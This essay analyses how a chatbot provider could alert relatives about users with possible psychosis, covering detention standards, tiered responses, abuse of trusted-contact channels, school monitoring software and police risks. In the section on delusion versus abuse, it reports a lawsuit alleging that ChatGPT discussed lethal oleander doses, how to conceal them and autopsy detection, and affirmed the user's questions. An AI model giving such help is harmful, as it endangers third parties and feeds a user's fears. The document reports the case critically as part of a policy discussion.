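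OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so it isn't clear whether the looser criteria increased the number. The total works out to about 15 referrals a week, compared with some 630,000 users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Police referrals aren't meant for people who are merely deluded, and at this rate they will almost never reach them.

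Clinicians use comparable standards when they decide whether to detain someone. In California, they can hold a person for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that, because of a mental disorder, the person is a danger to himself or others or is "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food and shelter. England's Mental Health Act 1983, as it stood before Parliament's 2025 reforms, also allowed detention for the patient's own health. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a state can't simply confine a harmless person who can live safely alone or with the help of willing family or friends. Since 1979, it has required "clear and convincing" evidence for longer confinement.

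An alert to a friend is much less intrusive than confinement in a locked ward, so it makes sense that OpenAI needs less evidence to send one. However, its thresholds cover only the clinical grounds of danger to oneself and danger to others, and leave out grave disability and serious damage to health, which are common reasons for acting in psychosis. A man who hasn't slept for four days and is giving away his savings may never mention suicide or violence.

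A threshold for psychosis alerts could require three kinds of evidence together: a probable delusion, a rapid change from the user's baseline, and signs that he is no longer looking after himself or is about to do something ruinous. A company can't examine a user before deciding, as a clinician would, so it should be slower to infer that he is neglecting himself than a doctor who can see that he has lost weight.

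### From a reply to an emergency call

A company has options between staying silent and sending an alert. It can start with the response that would do the least harm if mistaken, and go further only as the evidence and the danger grow.

| Response | Severity | Urgency | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the conversation | Any sign of a possible delusion | None needed | None beyond ordinary use |
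| Request for permission to contact someone | Signs that persist or worsen, or are costing the user sleep, work or friends | Days or weeks | The user's answer decides |
| Message to a named contact | A probable delusion with self-neglect or a risk of serious harm | Hours or days | Given in advance for this kind of alert |
| Emergency services | Danger to life | Minutes or hours | Not required |

A careful reply does a healthy user very little harm, so the company can offer one even when only 6% of its flags are correct. ChatGPT can also use the reply to gather better evidence, for example by asking whether the user is writing a story, how he has been sleeping and what a friend thought of the idea. A novelist can clear up the mistake in a sentence. If a user says he no longer needs sleep or friends, the company has good reason to go further.

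Asking for permission lets a user who never named a contact choose one. The question could frighten a user who already suspects surveillance, so ChatGPT should ask it plainly, explain what the message would contain and accept a refusal without arguing. A user who named a contact earlier has already given permission, so the company could write to that contact if the danger became serious, unless the user had withdrawn consent.

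When a life is in danger, the company should skip the earlier responses and call the emergency services. If a public mental health crisis team can come quickly enough, the company should call that team instead of the police.

Supporters of alerts without prior consent would add a message to a relative the user has not named as a contact, just before the emergency call. This message would need a higher probability threshold than one to a named contact, because the company might choose the wrong relative and the user has never agreed to the disclosure. American and European privacy law may also forbid the message.

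The Danish student's case would have justified a careful reply and then a request for his permission to contact his family. If he had refused, the company would not have contacted anyone, because he had not named a contact and his life wasn't in evident danger.

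## How a family channel could be abused or do harm

A provider that alerts relatives or takes reports from them is assuming that they want to help and know how. An abusive husband could use alerts to monitor his wife, or send reports to make her look ill. A devoted mother could also do harm by sending the police to a son who believes they are hunting him. To stop the husband, the provider mainly has to limit what he can learn and what his reports can trigger, whereas the mother mainly needs good advice and someone to call.

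### A controlling partner as the trusted contact

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another, usually a partner, through monitoring, isolation, threats and rules about daily life. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015, and police there recorded 43,774 offences in the year to March 2023. Many victims never go to the police, so the actual number of offences is higher.

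A controlling man could order his wife to name him as her trusted contact and watch while she did it. Once he accepted OpenAI's invitation, the company's records would look the same as if she had chosen him freely. OpenAI would then alert him whenever its reviewers were worried about her. If the alerts covered delusions, he would also have a written message from a well-known company suggesting that his wife was losing touch with reality.

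Abusers already call their partners crazy without help from an AI system. Warshaw and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 2,700 callers to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. About 86% said a partner had called them crazy. About half said a partner had threatened to tell the authorities they were crazy, to keep them from getting something they needed, such as custody of their children. The callers were looking for help with abuse, so the figures don't apply to couples in general.

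Most abusers don't need technical skill. Freed and colleagues (2018) spoke with 89 people in New York, including survivors of abuse and professionals who help them. They found that abusers often just used the victim's phone or account, because they knew the password, owned the device or could demand access. A man with his wife's phone could add himself as her contact while she slept. He could also pose as her, type that voices were telling her to hurt the children, and wait for the software to alert her mother. The messages would come from her account and phone, so a reviewer would have little reason to doubt that she wrote them.

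### False reports in divorce, custody and inheritance disputes

In 1860 the minister Theophilus Packard had his wife, Elizabeth, committed to an asylum in Illinois after she disagreed with his religious teaching. State law let a husband commit his wife without the evidence of insanity required in other cases. She spent three years in the asylum, and in 1864 a jury found her sane after deliberating for seven minutes.

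Someone could use a report to a chatbot company against a relative in court, even though the report can't lock anyone up. A father in a custody dispute might write to OpenAI that his former wife is psychotic, then show the court the acknowledgement as proof that he was worried. A nephew who wants to overturn his aunt's will has to show that she lacked the capacity to make it. If OpenAI's software had labelled her account "possible psychosis" the month she made the will, because she asked about talking to her late husband, the nephew could use the label as evidence, and a court might order her estate to hand over whatever records it could get.

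Child protection investigations give some idea of how common malicious reports are. Trocmé and Bala (2005) analysed a national sample of Canadian investigations of child abuse and neglect. Caseworkers judged that 4% of the reports were deliberate fabrications, rising to 12% where parents were disputing custody or access. If reports to AI companies followed the same pattern, most would be sincere even during a bitter separation. A provider should therefore take them seriously, but should not restrict an account on a former spouse's word alone.

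To make a false report less useful in court, the acknowledgement could state that OpenAI has made no finding about anyone.

### Fishing for an account, and impersonation

Some people would send a report only to find out whether someone uses a chatbot. OpenAI could send everyone the same reply, but small differences in how the form responds could still reveal the answer. In 2015 the security researcher Troy Hunt showed that the password-reset page of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, revealed who was a member. The page displayed the same words for every email address, but its layout changed slightly if the address had an account. A reporting form could reveal the same information by responding faster when it finds no account.

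If ChatGPT suddenly changed soon after a husband reported his wife, he could also identify her account by looking over her shoulder. OpenAI could wait a random number of days before changing anything visible, but a user who hasn't slept for days needs help sooner.

Impersonation is easier when a request seems urgent. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police, Bloomberg reported the following year. Posing as a user's relative would take less work than forging a police request. A false report of violence could be especially dangerous if the provider passed it to the police without verifying it. In 2017 a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding hostages, and an officer killed Andrew Finch, an innocent man at the address the caller had given.

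Criminals could also impersonate the provider. A text message warning that a daughter "may be in crisis", with a link, would fool many parents. At set-up, the user and the contact could agree on a phrase that every genuine alert would include, but some contacts would forget the phrase and others would click even if it was missing.

### What happened when school software raised alerts

Thousands of American school districts do something similar, using software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The software flags signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, not psychosis, and alerts school staff, who may then tell parents or the police. Adults who use ChatGPT have more independence than these pupils, but in both cases software reports concerns about a person to people who have power over them.

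An LGBTQ+ advocate reported that when schools in Durham, North Carolina, tried the monitoring software Gaggle, an alert about self-harm led to a pupil being outed to their family. The school board then stopped using the software. Newsday carried this account as part of an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. The investigation also found that Gaggle had potentially outed at least six pupils in Vancouver, Washington, to school officials.

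*Hidden Harms* (2022), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, found that 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils surveyed said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Among all pupils, the figure was 13%, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). Neither figure is the share of pupils who were outed, because many pupils can know the same person. Still, 47% of the LGBTQ+ pupils thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63% of other pupils. Many of the pupils with the most to lose from exposure would apparently accept an alert if they were in serious trouble.

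In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a student whom the software flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials said the software had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but no independent study has shown that such software reduces either.

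*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that only six described having people check the alerts. Twelve reported monitoring pupils around the clock, including outside school. Staff who receive alerts are often unprepared for them. CDT (2023) found that hasty reactions made matters worse for some pupils, and that only 31% of teachers at schools with monitoring had received guidance on using it privately and securely.

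Vancouver's schools also accidentally gave the investigation's reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents, some about suicide attempts. Anyone with a link could open them without a password. Gaggle now restricts access after 72 hours, and leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts who get an alert on their phones at night can open it quickly. OpenAI's alerts to trusted contacts contain no transcripts, so a misdirected one would reveal far less.

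Even a vague alert can expose a user's secrets, because a father who reads "please check in" will ask his daughter what is wrong. The true answer may be that she is gay, has stopped believing in the family's religion or plans to leave her husband. She then has to tell him or lie, when she may be barely coping.

### Delusion or a true account of abuse

James Gates, a North Carolina man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to murder him, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 5 November 2026. The suit makes nine claims, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). The complaint describes his wife's beliefs about him, including that he was spying on her, as "delusions".

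Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that, according to the suit, she asked ChatGPT whether oleander was poisonous, saying her husband might feed it to her undetected. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT discussing how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

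Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination in 2025, then dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. The claim that her beliefs were delusions comes from her husband, whom the beliefs were about, and no court has tested it. OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police.

If OpenAI's reviewers had read such messages at the time, they could have understood them in two ways. A deluded woman might be planning to kill her husband, who would need a warning. Or a frightened woman might be trying to find out how her husband could kill her, and warning him would reveal that she suspected him. It could also reveal that she was thinking of leaving, which is often dangerous. Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared 220 women murdered by a partner in 11 American cities with 343 abused women who were not killed. The risk of murder was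 about nine times as high for women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him.

Less dramatic messages, like those of the woman with a tracker in her car, can be just as ambiguous. If a woman writes that her husband knows everything she says when he's out, ChatGPT could ask how she can tell. She might answer that the kettle told her, which would suggest illness, or that he repeated a phone call word for word, which would suggest spying. But people with delusions often give plausible evidence, and victims of abuse can sound confused. Nearly three-quarters of the hotline callers said a partner had deliberately tried to make them feel they were losing their minds.

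Trained readers also have trouble recognizing delusions. Aquilina and colleagues asked two people with training in clinical psychology to label messages from simulated users. Their labels matched the script fairly well for distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect) and less well for delusion (0.57). The scripted delusions were about sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI and spiritual missions. Accusations against a husband would probably be harder to judge, since they could be true.

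A woman can also be both ill and abused. *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence*, a large Swedish study, found that people with psychiatric disorders were three to four times as likely as their unaffected siblings to be victims of violence, and that their risk of committing it was raised by about as much. So even if a provider has good evidence that a woman is delusional, it can't assume that her husband is safe.

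OpenAI could take some steps without knowing who was telling the truth. ChatGPT could refuse to explain how to hide a poison and could offer the number of a domestic abuse helpline. If the user had named more than one contact, an alert could go to someone she hasn't accused, such as her sister, who could help whether or not her fear was justified. If she described a plan to kill, the company could go to the police and let them work out whom to warn.

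### When an alert seems to prove the delusion

Suppose a man believes that his mother and OpenAI are secretly watching him. If OpenAI writes to his mother about his messages, his belief becomes partly true. When she visits and he asks how she knew something was wrong, she has to either lie or tell him that the company wrote to her. The truth would give him real evidence for his fear, but he would have even stronger evidence if she lied and he later found the message on her phone.

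She may also try to argue him out of the belief. Psychiatrists question delusions cautiously because a patient who feels challenged can become defensive and stop cooperating, but a worried mother has no reason to know that. The alert could help by including brief advice to ask how he has been sleeping, avoid debating the belief, and leave if he seems afraid of her.

That last instruction is important when the relative is part of the delusion. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly came to see his father as a foreign agent. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, believed she had tried to poison him through his car's vents, according to the lawsuit that Collins and colleagues describe. *Caregiver Reports of Patient-Initiated Violence in Psychosis* lists feeling personally threatened among the risk factors for violence, along with symptoms of mania, younger age and the use of several drugs. If a mother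 arrives unannounced and demands her son's laptop, he may think she has come to harm him.

### How often relatives are attacked

When a person with psychosis kills someone, the victim is usually someone they know, most often a relative. A meta-analysis, *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals*, estimates that about 13% of these offenders target strangers. *Homicide in the context of psychosis* found a similar pattern in Canada, where the offenders were also more likely than other forensic patients to live with their families. Relatives may therefore be at greater risk partly because they are nearby.

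Non-fatal attacks are harder to count. In a Chinese forensic sample, relatives made up 28.9% of the victims of people with schizophrenia, but *Research on interpersonal violence in schizophrenia* cites other studies with figures from 13% to 69%. The range is wide partly because families often tolerate violence and call the police only after a serious injury.

Carers report much more violence. *Informal Caregiving Relationships in Psychosis* cites studies in which 50–60% of carers had at some time experienced violence from the person they looked after, and about a third had experienced it in the past year. Patients might describe some of these incidents differently, but *Prevalence of violence by people living with severe mental illness*, a review of violence against relatives, found only two studies based on patients' reports, compared with 25 based on relatives' reports.

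The danger may be greater early in the illness, when many of the chatbot cases occur. In a large British study of first-episode psychosis, nearly 40% of patients were aggressive when they first came into contact with services, and more than half of those were physically violent. But aggression often brings people to services, so the rate among all people in a first episode is probably lower.

Few people with psychosis commit serious violence in a given year. *Absolute risks of self-harm and interpersonal violence by diagnostic category* followed patients after their first discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Within a year, 4.2% of the men and 0.68% of the women had committed violence against another person. Within ten years, 13.5% of men with schizophrenia or related disorders had done so, compared with 17.9% of male patients overall.

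Violence against partners is rarer still. In a Swedish study, *Mental disorders and intimate partner violence perpetrated by men towards women*, 0.8% of men with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders committed it over about four years, compared with 0.4% of other men. Their unaffected brothers also had a rate of 0.8%, so family background may explain some of the difference. The rate was 1.7% for men with alcohol use disorder.

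Homicide by people with psychosis is extremely rare. In Finland, they kill about one stranger per 4.5 million inhabitants a year. If strangers are 13% of the victims there too, the rate for all victims is about one per 600,000 inhabitants. A provider that warned every mother of a deluded son that he might attack her would frighten many families and protect very few. The provider has much better reason to mention danger if the son has written that his mother is his enemy.

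### When a worried relative calls the police

A father who lives 300 miles away gets an alert and rings his son, who doesn't answer. He knows only that a company is worried about his son, so he may well ask the police to visit. An alert meant to involve family instead of armed police can therefore still lead to a police visit.

In June 2020 the family of Ejaz Choudry, a 62-year-old man with schizophrenia in Mississauga, Ontario, called a non-emergency line because he hadn't been taking his medication. Police, who had learned that he had a knife, forced their way in from his balcony, and an officer shot him dead. His family said relatives had offered to go in and calm him. Ontario's police watchdog decided not to charge the officer.

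The Washington Post counted fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024, and about one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. The count covers every kind of encounter, including armed robberies. There is no national count of welfare checks, so nobody can calculate how often one ends in a death, though the fraction must be tiny.

A visit is much more likely to end in hospital. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven. Some of those pupils may have needed to be hospitalized. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

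An alert could reduce police visits by giving the father another number to call first. In the United States, this could be the 988 crisis line. According to 988, fewer than 2% of its calls involve the emergency services. A local crisis team could then visit, where one exists. The alert could also advise the father to tell any officers who do go what his son is afraid of and whether his son has a weapon.

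### Safeguards and what they miss

No safeguard deals with all of these risks, and an abuser who controls the user's phone can get around several of them.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Private nomination | A partner pressing the user to name him | A partner who watches her choose |
| Periodic reconfirmation | A contact who was safe once but no longer is | Danger that begins between checks |
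| Silent removal | Retaliation against a user who drops a contact | A partner who inspects her settings |
| No transcripts | Exposure of sexuality, faith or a plan to leave | A relative who demands to read the chat |
| More than one contact | An alert to the one person she fears | A safe contact who tells the dangerous one |
| Notice to the user | Secret reporting and simple misunderstandings | Panic in someone who suspects surveillance |
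| Appeal | Lasting restrictions after a false report | Harm from an alert that someone has already read |
| Audit | Careless reviews and repeated malicious reports | The first mistake |

Letting users remove a contact immediately and silently conflicts with the waiting period that would suit some people with bipolar disorder. A woman who removes her violent husband needs the change to take effect at once, without a message to him. But the woman who thinks her brother is poisoning her may have chosen a three-day wait while she was well. OpenAI could let anyone skip the wait by ticking "I don't feel safe with this person", but the woman who fears her brother would tick it too. Because OpenAI can't tell the two women apart, and a mistake about the husband could get someone killed, it is better to honour the tick in both cases and alert another contact.

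Not telling a contact that they have been removed can also do harm. A brother who thinks he is still the contact may stop ringing his sister because he expects OpenAI to tell him if something is wrong. When she removes him, the provider could ask whether she wants him to know, and tell him only if she says yes.

Notifying users about alerts to relatives is hard to get right. Advance notice lets a user correct a mistake or object before a message reaches her husband. But if her husband reads her phone, he also sees the notice, and if she is paranoid, it may frighten her more than the alert itself. OpenAI could show the notice only inside the conversation, never on the lock screen, although an abuser with her password could still open the conversation. It could also let users choose, while they are well, whether to be notified before every alert or only afterwards.

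Leaving chat transcripts out of an alert to relatives protects the user's privacy, but it also makes it harder for them to judge how serious the problem is. A father who lives 300 miles away is then more likely to call the police. If the user had written instructions while well, he would know what to do without seeing anything from the chats, but only someone who has been ill before is likely to write them.

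Auditors need records to find a former husband who has reported the same woman nine times, or a reviewer who approves every alert. The same records could leak, as the Vancouver pupils' documents did, or help the nephew who is contesting his aunt's will. A provider could delete the conversation extracts within weeks and keep only the dates, the type of concern and the reviewer's decision, filed under a code instead of a name. Auditors could then count alerts and spot repeated reports, but they couldn't check whether the reviewer had been right about the aunt.
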